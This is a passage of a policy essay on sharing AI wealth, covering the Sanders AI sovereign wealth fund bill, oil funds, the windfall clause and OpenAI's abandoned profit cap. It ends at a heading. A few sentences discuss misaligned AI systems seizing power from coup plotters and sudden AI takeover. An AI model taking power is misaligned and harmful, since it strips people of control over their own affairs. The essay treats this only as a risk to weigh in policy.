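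Another reason to agree early on how to share the gains is that nobody yet knows for certain who will build superintelligence or when. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that this uncertainty makes a bargain possible. An extra dollar usually matters less to a person the richer she is, so most people would gain from an agreement to share the winnings, much as they gain from insurance. They would also gain from an agreement to share power, because most people would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of running ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of running none, although the average number of lives is the same.

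An agreement to share the gains from AI works like insurance, so it has to be in place before anyone knows which companies will win. By late 2026 a small number of companies are well ahead of the rest, and those that expect to win have less reason to sign than they did in 2020. But none of them can be sure of staying ahead, so they still have some reason to sign.

The hardest objection to the closing-window argument is that a bargain may not outlast the power that produced it. If the owners of AI can ignore citizens in 2040, they may have no reason to keep a promise made in 2027. Governments have seized property and revoked rights many times. The argument therefore requires some institutions to remain effective after the people who created them have lost their leverage. The oil evidence offers some support, since countries that had strong democratic institutions before they discovered oil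 mostly kept them. That evidence is a reason to prefer arrangements that are hard to reverse over a benefit that each year's budget can cut.

Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that only total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced it. They infer that later governments are unlikely to share AI wealth equally. But labour was valuable throughout that history, and bargaining never levelled wealth peacefully then either. A guaranteed minimum therefore looks like a more realistic aim for the next few years than equality.

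Some people would rather wait until an aligned AI can help design fair institutions. It might, for instance, find ways for billions of people to reach agreements that no parliament could. Drago and Laine would welcome this but expect AI to replace workers before the technology and the institutions for it are ready. The owners of AI would also have no reason to adopt a design just because it was good. There is still a case for waiting to settle the details, because nobody yet knows how large the profits will be, which companies will earn them or what work will be left for people. A law that fixed the size of a dividend now would probably get it wrong. Legislators could establish now that everyone is entitled to a share, and set the rates when they know more.

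Legislators' limited time is a more immediate constraint, but some sharing measures also help with safety. For example, outside scrutiny of who uses a company's most capable models makes a coup harder and may also catch a model that misbehaves. A large new system of payments does not also help with safety, so people who think superintelligence may arrive within a few years have good reason to want safety law passed first.

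### Everyone bears the risk

The argument from fairness would hold even if workers had no power to lose. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, its builders expose her to that risk without asking her, so fairness requires that she share in the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk that others impose on them, especially when no one could compensate them for the harm itself, as would be the case after extinction.

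Compensating the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 at Jones's figure of $100,000 each for a 1 per cent risk of death would cost $760 trillion, about nine times the world's output in 2017. His figure is based on American values and is too high for poorer countries, where people have less to spend on avoiding the risk, but no company could pay even a tenth of the total. Builders could therefore only promise people a share of the gains if the venture succeeds, rather than pay them in advance.

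Success could make that promise affordable. In 2017, 5 per cent of world output would have given each person about $530. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the world economy would have to grow to about $6 quadrillion for the same share to give everyone $40,000 a year. That is 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries, or roughly six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. At 30 per cent a year, the growth rate in Growiec and Prettner's central example, they would take about 16.

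Under these conditions, Bostrom and colleagues say, the most important thing is that generosity does not fall to zero. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If 0.1 per cent of a state's output would give everyone in the world an excellent life, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1 per cent matters far more than the difference between giving 0.1 and 10 per cent.

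Sharing gets cheaper as the gains grow, but rich people and states do not always give even small amounts, and Drago and Laine point out that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. The low cost is a better reason to promise early than to wait, because a promise that takes effect only after enormous growth costs very little to make now. Even with such a promise, $40,000 might buy much less than it does today if machines competed for land and energy, and the recipients would still depend on whoever paid it.

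Bostrom and colleagues caution that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without crediting them for wider benefits, could produce worse incentives than having no rule. The girl in Azerbaijan might gain a great deal from new medicines without any formal claim on AI profits, but she and her government might be unable to pay for them. Money may also not settle her complaint, because she didn't agree to take the risk and a later payment is not the same as being asked. Most people would probably accept a generous share as a fair settlement for a one-in-a-million risk, but if the risk were one in ten, fairness would seem more like a reason to stop the builders.

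### If loss of control is likely

The fairness argument therefore leads to a different conclusion for someone who expects humans to lose control soon. A claim to a share of the gains is worth little if the gains will probably never arrive, while the complaint about imposed risk gets stronger as the risk rises. The case for bargaining early over income also depends on people being able to receive that income later. Citizens who think that P is 10 per cent and have only a few more years of leverage would do better to use it to demand safer development.

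The argument about coups holds up better. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. The same comment allows that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment works, since the AI would have followed the plotters' instructions, but that evidence would not exist before the attempt. Restricting what a few insiders can do with AI is therefore worthwhile whether alignment fails or succeeds, because a coup could let misaligned systems take power, and aligned systems would be reliable tools for plotters.

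Whether the risk of losing control of AI is high or low, gradual disempowerment matters only if the transition is slow. If misaligned AI is likely to take over suddenly within a few years, the economy has no time to drift away from human needs, and spending money to slow that drift would not prevent the takeover. If the transition takes decades, the drift may make up most of a high risk of losing control, and protecting people's economic and political influence would then help reduce that risk.

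When loss of control looks unlikely, all four arguments apply, and bargaining over income becomes much more important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and adoption to be slow. But slow adoption would also keep labour valuable for longer, leaving more time to bargain. The case for hurrying is strongest for people who expect AI to replace most workers quickly and still obey its owners.

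## Public ownership by law: the bill for half of each large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. It would make every large AI company give half of its shares to a public fund. The fund would vote those shares and pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. Sanders wants the public to have power as well as income. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

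### Which companies would pay, and how

A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. That covers chip designers and makers of AI-guided industrial robots as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The threshold is based on sales, not profits, so companies that lose money could also owe the tax. Under the text of the bill, only receipts from the AI businesses count, although Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) describes the threshold as counting money from every source.

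Companies would have to issue new shares to the Treasury rather than hand over existing ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more. An investor who owned 10 per cent would then own 5. The rule applies to each class of share separately, so it would also dilute founders' shares that carry extra votes. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30, while the fund would hold 50.

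Whenever a covered company later sold shares to investors or gave them to staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury for nothing. Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, calls the tax one-time, but that would be true only for a company that never issued another share.

This second rule could do more damage than the first to a company that still needs money. Suppose a company is worth $900 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells new shares for $100 billion. The company is now worth $1,000 billion, so the new investors need a 10 per cent stake for their $100 billion. The fund keeps its 50 per cent, and the older private shareholders drop from 50 per cent to 40. Their holding falls from $450 billion to $400 billion, while the fund gains $50 billion without investing anything. The older shareholders break even only if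 the company turns the new $100 billion into $200 billion of extra value.

Neither borrowing nor reinvesting profits would trigger the matching issue. Companies would therefore borrow more, and the rule would hurt young companies without profits the most. Congress could fix much of this by exempting shares sold for cash at the market price. In the example, the fund's holding would then fall to 45 per cent.

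The threshold also creates a problem, because a company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a 50% stake. Start-up investors would take this into account from the beginning, and some founders would sell their companies or limit sales to stay below the threshold. A levy that rose gradually with company size would reduce this problem.

AI companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. The AI company could not lend to a non-AI company, share directors with one or enter a joint venture with one, and no entity engaged in other business could hold it. Read literally, that last condition would force Google and Amazon to give up their stakes in Anthropic. Google would also have to work out which company owned the models that run inside its search engine. The telephone company AT&T had almost two years to break itself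 up in the 1980s, and its local networks were much easier to tell apart.

### What half the votes would do

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each board as those shares allowed. Exactly half of the votes is enough to block any resolution that needs a majority, and would usually be enough to pass one, since some of the other shareholders rarely vote.

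The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not a high return for the public. The fund's directors could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. This power is much stronger than an ordinary investor's, and it most directly addresses the worry that citizens with an income but no influence would be at the mercy of whoever pays them.

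The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. The minority leaders would submit no lists, although Sanders's summary calls the names bipartisan. Senior minority members of the relevant committees would have to be consulted on five of the seats. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that held both chambers could fill the other seats with sympathetic independents. Commissioners would serve five years, could hold no financial interest in a covered company, and would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

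### A thousand dollars a year

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, so the covered businesses must be worth about $14 trillion. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of roughly 342 million Americans.

| AI share prices | Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the June 2026 level | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |
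| June 2026 level | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Double the June 2026 level | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,047 |

The payment is yearly. Reason's title has it as monthly, which would require a fund of about $82 trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the $7 trillion is hard to check because Sanders's office does not list the companies included. Half of Anthropic was worth less than $0.5 trillion at its May valuation, so most of the money must come from chipmakers and the AI divisions of big technology groups. Nobody can know what those divisions are worth on their own until the groups split.

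The transfer would be very progressive. If Americans hold AI shares in the same proportions as other public shares, the richest tenth of households would bear 93 per cent of the loss and the poorer half 1 per cent. Of a $7 trillion loss, the poorer half would bear $70 billion, a one-time loss of about $400 per person, and each of them would receive perhaps $1,000 a year. Foreign investors would also bear some of the loss.

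It is less certain that anybody would receive $1,000. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value over the year, less running costs, on direct payments and on health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress would decide how much to pay out in cash, and anything it spent on the other purposes would leave less for the payments. A later Congress could stop the payments altogether.

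It is also unclear where $350 billion in cash would come from. The fund would own shares, and under the bill no payout may require selling them. To raise the whole sum from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Companies that are still borrowing and selling shares to build data centres will not do that. The commission could choose to sell shares, but if it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, the public's stake in each company would fall from half to about 30 per cent after ten years, and its votes would shrink too.

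### What Alaska and Norway did with oil

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 and puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into it. The fund now holds more than $89 billion and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

Politics explains much of this variation. Alaska set the dividend by formula until 2016, when a governor halved it to save money. Legislators have since set it each year as part of the budget. Five per cent of the fund would give each of some 740,000 Alaskans about $6,000, six times what they received in 2025. Most of the difference pays for public services in a state without an income tax, so Alaskans still benefit from it. But if Congress divided Sanders's fund in the same proportion, each American would get about $170 in cash.

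Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether Alaska's dividend discourages work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Because no other state is quite like Alaska, they compared it with a weighted mix of states whose employment had followed Alaska's before 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent. They explain these results by suggesting that some people worked less while others found jobs because residents spent the money locally.

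Sanders's payment would be about the same size as Alaska's, so the study is good evidence that it would not lead many people to stop working. The boost to local spending might be weaker, since the Alaskan money came largely from oil sold elsewhere. The study cannot show what people would do with a payment large enough to live on.

Norway's oil fund is far larger per person. It is worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, or about $400,000 for each Norwegian. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 for each American. Norway's government spends the money on public services instead of sending people cheques. By its own guideline, it spends about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, or roughly $12,000 a head.

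The fund also spreads Norway's oil money over thousands of companies abroad and owns no more than 10 per cent of any listed company, a limit that critics of the Sanders plan cite in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Sanders would instead give Americans a large stake in one industry.

### AI companies are not oil wells

In both places the state owned the oil before any company pumped it. The findings at the head of S. 4825 similarly call AI a public resource, because companies trained their models on the books, songs, code and conversations of many generations. That is a fair reason for the public to have some claim, but it does not show that the public should own half, since the models also required engineers, chips and investors' money. Nor does it explain why only Americans should be paid, when people all over the world wrote the books and the code.

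Oil deposits are also known to be valuable before the state taxes them, and they cannot move to another country. Much of an AI company's value is a guess about future profits. Anthropic, for example, still makes an operating loss. A tax on oil profits raises money when there are profits, while a fund of AI shares might wait years for its first large dividend.

Norway's 78 per cent tax deters less investment than it otherwise would because the state bears a similar share of the costs. Companies deduct what they spend on exploration and drilling, and the state refunds the tax value of some losses. Under S. 4825, the public would take half of an investment's value without contributing to its cost.

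The comparison with oil works better if a few companies come to dominate AI and earn far more than they need to stay in business. Economists call this excess profit rent, and a government can take much of it without discouraging production. Transformative AI might create larger rents than oil ever did. In 2026 it is too early to distinguish such rents from the ordinary profits that people need to expect before they will invest.

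A fund that owns only AI shares makes some sense as insurance, though it would be a poor pension. The fund would grow if AI succeeded and took over people's work, which is when they would need the money. If AI disappointed, the payment would shrink, but people would still have their wages. The insurance would fail if AI shares crashed and brought down the wider economy. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) compares the present boom with the canal, railway and dot-com manias, and notes that a handful of companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

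Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. This is true in the sense that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund for bailouts. But losses would still hurt people who had come to rely on the payment.

### Intel, and politicians as shareholders

The US government has already become a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel without a law like this one. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, which leaves a paper gain of about $94 per American.

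The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything, so taxpayers share in Intel's success but have little formal say in how it is run. Under the Sanders bill, by contrast, the government would take its shares without payment, hold half of each large AI company and be expected to use its votes.

Politics has affected the government's stake in Intel even though the government has no seat on the board. President Trump suggested the stake to Intel's chief executive days after calling for him to resign, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS that the government is meant to be a referee but now has a stake in the teams. American Action Forum expects the Sanders fund to be worse, with directors pursuing political agendas and companies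 using their government connections to keep out competitors. It also points out that one owner would have seats on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate them, but directors with identical instructions may end up coordinating anyway.

Governments can, however, put pressure on companies without owning shares in them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after a scandal, Trump lobbied the board directly and the board reinstated Huang within days. The government held no stake in Nvidia. A commission that publishes its votes would at least be easier to monitor than a president's direct lobbying. But a president who can sway a board with no votes could probably do much more through a friendly commission that holds half of them.

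### Courts, borders and money from harm

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and it requires Congress to divide any direct tax among the states by population. The bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, presumably to avoid both rules. Opponents would answer that it looks more like a charge on owning the company, because every company above the threshold hands over half its shares however much AI activity it carries out. No court has decided a case quite like it. Buying the shares would be legally safer but would cost $7 trillion, more than a fifth of a year's US output.

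Moving abroad would be difficult for existing companies. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US law would still treat the combined company as American if the AI company's old shareholders owned more than half of it. The same would apply if the combined company's managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. An exception covers groups with substantial business in the foreign company's home country. These rules do much less to stop founders from starting new companies in London or Singapore. How many would do so depends on how much they gain from American investors and engineers, and nobody has a good estimate.

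On the left, The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* welcomes the bill as a start but warns that the public would own a profitable and toxic asset, since every citizen would profit from companies that displace workers and use vast amounts of electricity. One reply is that people will suffer these harms whether or not they are paid, and that the commission could vote to reduce them. But the payment would also change what voters want. If a new safety rule cut AI share prices by a tenth, it would cost each American about $100 a year, and the companies would surely tell voters so.

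Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both raised the idea of a public fund, may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits.

Sanders seems ready to accept a smaller fund. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in developing the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These restrictions would probably lower the value of the shares he wants the public to own. The proposal also means he does not rely on the fund's votes alone to keep AI under control.

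### A British version

Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the British parliament, proposes a gentler approach in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). He calls for a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. The company would give up that share in return for something it needs, such as electricity. Another 315 British data-centre projects have applied to join the grid, and companies such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033.

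Byrne wants AI to spread faster and thinks people will resist it if they expect to gain nothing from it. He cites a poll in which 65 per cent of the British public thought the benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 per cent thought society would share them fairly. His approach also suits a country that hosts data centres but not the headquarters of the leading AI companies, and so has little to gain from a levy on shares.

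The drawback is the fund's small size. Byrne would build on the existing UK Sovereign AI Fund, which started with £500 million. Five per cent of that is £25 million, or about 36 pence for each person in Britain. A fund that grows by bargaining would need many good bargains over some years before its dividend was large enough to notice.

### Prospects in Congress

S. 4825 went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. By mid-August it had no other sponsor and the committee had taken no recorded action, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

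He would do so in a friendlier Congress. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had described the bill as unlikely to pass under Republican control, but in November the Democrats won both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats. They would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and two-thirds of the House to override a veto. The Senate can pass some tax measures with a simple majority, but an order to break up companies would probably not qualify.

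Trump is less hostile to public stakes than that suggests. In June he said a government share in AI firms could be "a partnership with the American public", according to Columbia Gorge News. TAG24 reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put the shares into investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Either plan could lead to a voluntary stake much smaller than half, closer to the one the government holds in Intel. Sanders has dismissed the ideas from Trump and AI executives as an offer to hand back 5 per cent of profits.

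## Promises by the companies: windfall clause, profit cap and public wealth fund

A company can promise to share its gains without waiting for a law. The promises discussed since 2019 include a donation tied to future profits, a limit on what investors can earn, and a gift of shares to a public fund. As with any agreement made in advance, the company may break its promise once the profits arrive.

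### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes limiting the clause to profits that no company could earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The donation works like an income tax with rising brackets, except that the brackets are based on the company's profit as a share of world output.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Donation from the profit in this bracket |
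|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so donations would start at a yearly profit of about $120 billion, close to what the world's most profitable companies earned in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic still make operating losses, so they would owe nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit, or about $49 each for 10 billion people.

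This is a small amount for a company whose profit is almost 2 per cent of world output. The rates are low partly because O'Keefe and colleagues want companies that sign to stay competitive with companies that don't.

The promise is also cheap when a company makes it early. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching that profit by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year for ever. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. Discounting at the 10 per cent a year they mention gives about $1 billion, so they may have used a slightly higher rate.

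### What would make the promise binding

The low expected cost matters legally. American directors must act in their company's interest, but courts let them give to charity because a good reputation can benefit the company. Courts also judge a decision by what it was worth at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was tiny. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay in 2005, but nobody knew then how much they would be worth.

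This defence gets weaker as the windfall becomes more likely. If directors today saw a 10 per cent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2040, the expected cost of signing would be more than $125 billion, and shareholders would have a much better case for objecting. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. Their directors could therefore defend a large gift more easily than most.

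The law may let directors sign such a promise but not make their successors keep it. A press release is not legally binding, and courts do not usually enforce a promised gift unless the giver receives something in return, although some American courts make an exception for charities. A serious clause would therefore be a contract with an outside body, such as a charitable trust, that could inspect the company's accounts and afford to sue. The contract would have to cover subsidiaries and any company that later bought the business, or the profits could end up in a firm that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use loopholes, creative accounting or evasion, and leave most of the work on enforcement for later.

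The trust would also have to be independent of the company, because the two parties to a contract can agree to cancel it. If the same people ran both, they could cancel the promise whenever it became inconvenient. No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI had adopted a promise with a similar purpose nine months before the paper appeared, and its history shows why independence matters.

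### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff. In that case, the cap would have given most of the value to the non-profit. Investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns, so the cap was more than a statement of intent. But OpenAI also said in the announcement that it might change the arrangement as the world changed.

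The cap may have started to rise before OpenAI abandoned it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the limit would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 1,000 times after 13 years.

In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would remove its profit cap. In an explanation published by OpenAI, he said the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not when there were many strong competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) Fortune (2025) reports that Altman also said easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

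The restructuring took effect in October 2025. Investors, staff and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, all hold ordinary shares with uncapped returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former staff held the rest. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

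Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI negotiated the caps separately with each investor, so the comparison below uses an invented combined cap of $1 trillion for investors and staff, who would have received their money first.

| Total returns from OpenAI | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
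| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The non-profit is better off with shares if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but the cap would have given it several times as much if OpenAI came to earn a large part of the world's income. The extra shares narrow this gap, but OpenAI describes them only as "significant". The exchange therefore gave the non-profit valuable assets sooner but took away most of its protection against extreme concentration of wealth.

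The timing also suggests that the promise was about to become expensive. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring. An investor who bought in when it was worth less than $5 billion would already have reached a cap of 100 times, unless later share sales had diluted her stake. This is only one case, and Altman's point about competition is reasonable, since investors can choose a rival with no cap. But OpenAI's 2019 announcement already discussed the danger of a competitive race, and any company that makes such a promise is likely to have competitors when payment is due.

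The non-profit was entitled to the excess profits, and its own board approved the exchange. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the main outside check. Taylor (2025) says in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with them. Taylor chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company. A trust with no directors in common with OpenAI might have demanded more.

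The foundation is still rich, with shares worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 0.02 per cent of its wealth. One year is too short to judge it by, especially since it received the shares in late October. It plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protection against the risks of AI. It also appoints all the company's directors. But members of the public have no claim on its money and no vote on how the foundation spends it.

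### Altman's plan to tax companies in shares

Altman had proposed a much larger, compulsory scheme in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year into an American Equity Fund, in shares. Landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, in cash. The fund would distribute the money and shares to every adult citizen.

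He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, and he assumed that both would double. A tax of 2.5 per cent on $160 trillion raises $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. His estimate is lower because the tax would reduce the price of land.

Altman had supported basic income since 2016 and helped pay for a large trial of it. The 2021 plan already included a regular payment to everyone, made partly in assets. In 2024 he raised the idea of giving people a share of computing capacity instead of cash, and by 2026 he was promoting a public fund that would own part of the AI companies.

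His later proposals would also have OpenAI give up much less. Under the 2021 plan, a company would hand over nearly 5 per cent of its shares in the first two years and about 22 per cent in the first ten. The stake he discussed with the government in 2026 was a one-time transfer of 5 per cent.

### A public fund and a donated stake

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals that it calls "early and exploratory". One of them is a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, including people who own no shares (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI presented the paper as the start of a discussion and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on the ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, argues that the paper cast OpenAI as humanity's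 responsible guide just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Altman raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. OpenAI would donate shares to start the fund, which would pay citizens. The two sides had not settled the details when the talks became public in June 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. People in the industry were then discussing stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants “could be a beautiful thing”*.

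The Financial Times reported the figure of 5 per cent in July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* adds that OpenAI wanted the other leading AI companies to give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts (the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025) or another fund for American households.

President Trump has been friendly but vague since then. In late September he ruled out nationalising the AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By late November he was talking about a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia instead (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced any terms by early December.

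### What 5 per cent would pay

OpenAI's November 2026 funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price when it listed its shares. The table assumes that a fund pays out 5 per cent of its value each year to 342 million Americans.

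| Donated stake | Value of the stake | Value per American | Payment per American, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $12.5 billion | $37 | $1.83 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9.14 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic | $137.5 billion | $402 | $20 |
| 5% of OpenAI at ten times its present value | $625 billion | $1,827 | $91 |

For a fund to pay everyone $1,000 a year, roughly what Senator Sanders's compulsory fund promises, the companies that donated 5 per cent would need a combined value of about $137 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

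Even $9 a year would probably have to come from selling shares. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it has no profits to pay out as dividends. The fund's percentage stake would also shrink whenever OpenAI issued new shares. A 5 per cent stake held before OpenAI raised $122 billion in March would have fallen to about 4.3 per cent.

A windfall clause would produce nothing at this stage, so a stake is more useful if AI companies are very successful but not enormously profitable. At today's world output, the clause would take more than 5 per cent of a company's profit only if that profit exceeded $1.5 trillion a year. Above that level, it would take much more than the stake would. A company could combine the two by donating a small stake now and promising more if its profits became enormous.

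### Anthropic's position

Anthropic prefers policies that governments would apply to every company. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches recommendations to how badly AI disrupts work. In the mildest scenario, with unemployment around 5 per cent, Anthropic would open existing investment accounts to more people and more kinds of assets. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter from a non-profit that works on sharing the gains from AI, says that children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs could withdraw money from the accounts. Anthropic would also support slowing AI development if workers lost jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided the same limits applied to all firms.

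Anthropic is researching remedies for its worst case, in which unemployment reaches 25 per cent, but is not yet recommending any, according to Gizmodo. These include UBI, sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI, and giving workers part of the companies. The money might come from higher taxes on capital gains or consumption, or from a levy on the use of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Fortune (2026) reports.

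Both Anthropic and the administration deny having discussed a government stake in the company. Companies could not opt out of a general tax, so it would not put generous ones at a disadvantage, and competition would be less of an excuse for dropping it. But supporting a future tax costs Anthropic nothing until a government introduces one. So far Anthropic has committed $200 million to research and trials of economic policies, about 0.6 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its founders' pledge to give away most of their shares is worth far more, but it is a personal promise and they will choose who receives the money.

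### Would a small stake buy protection?

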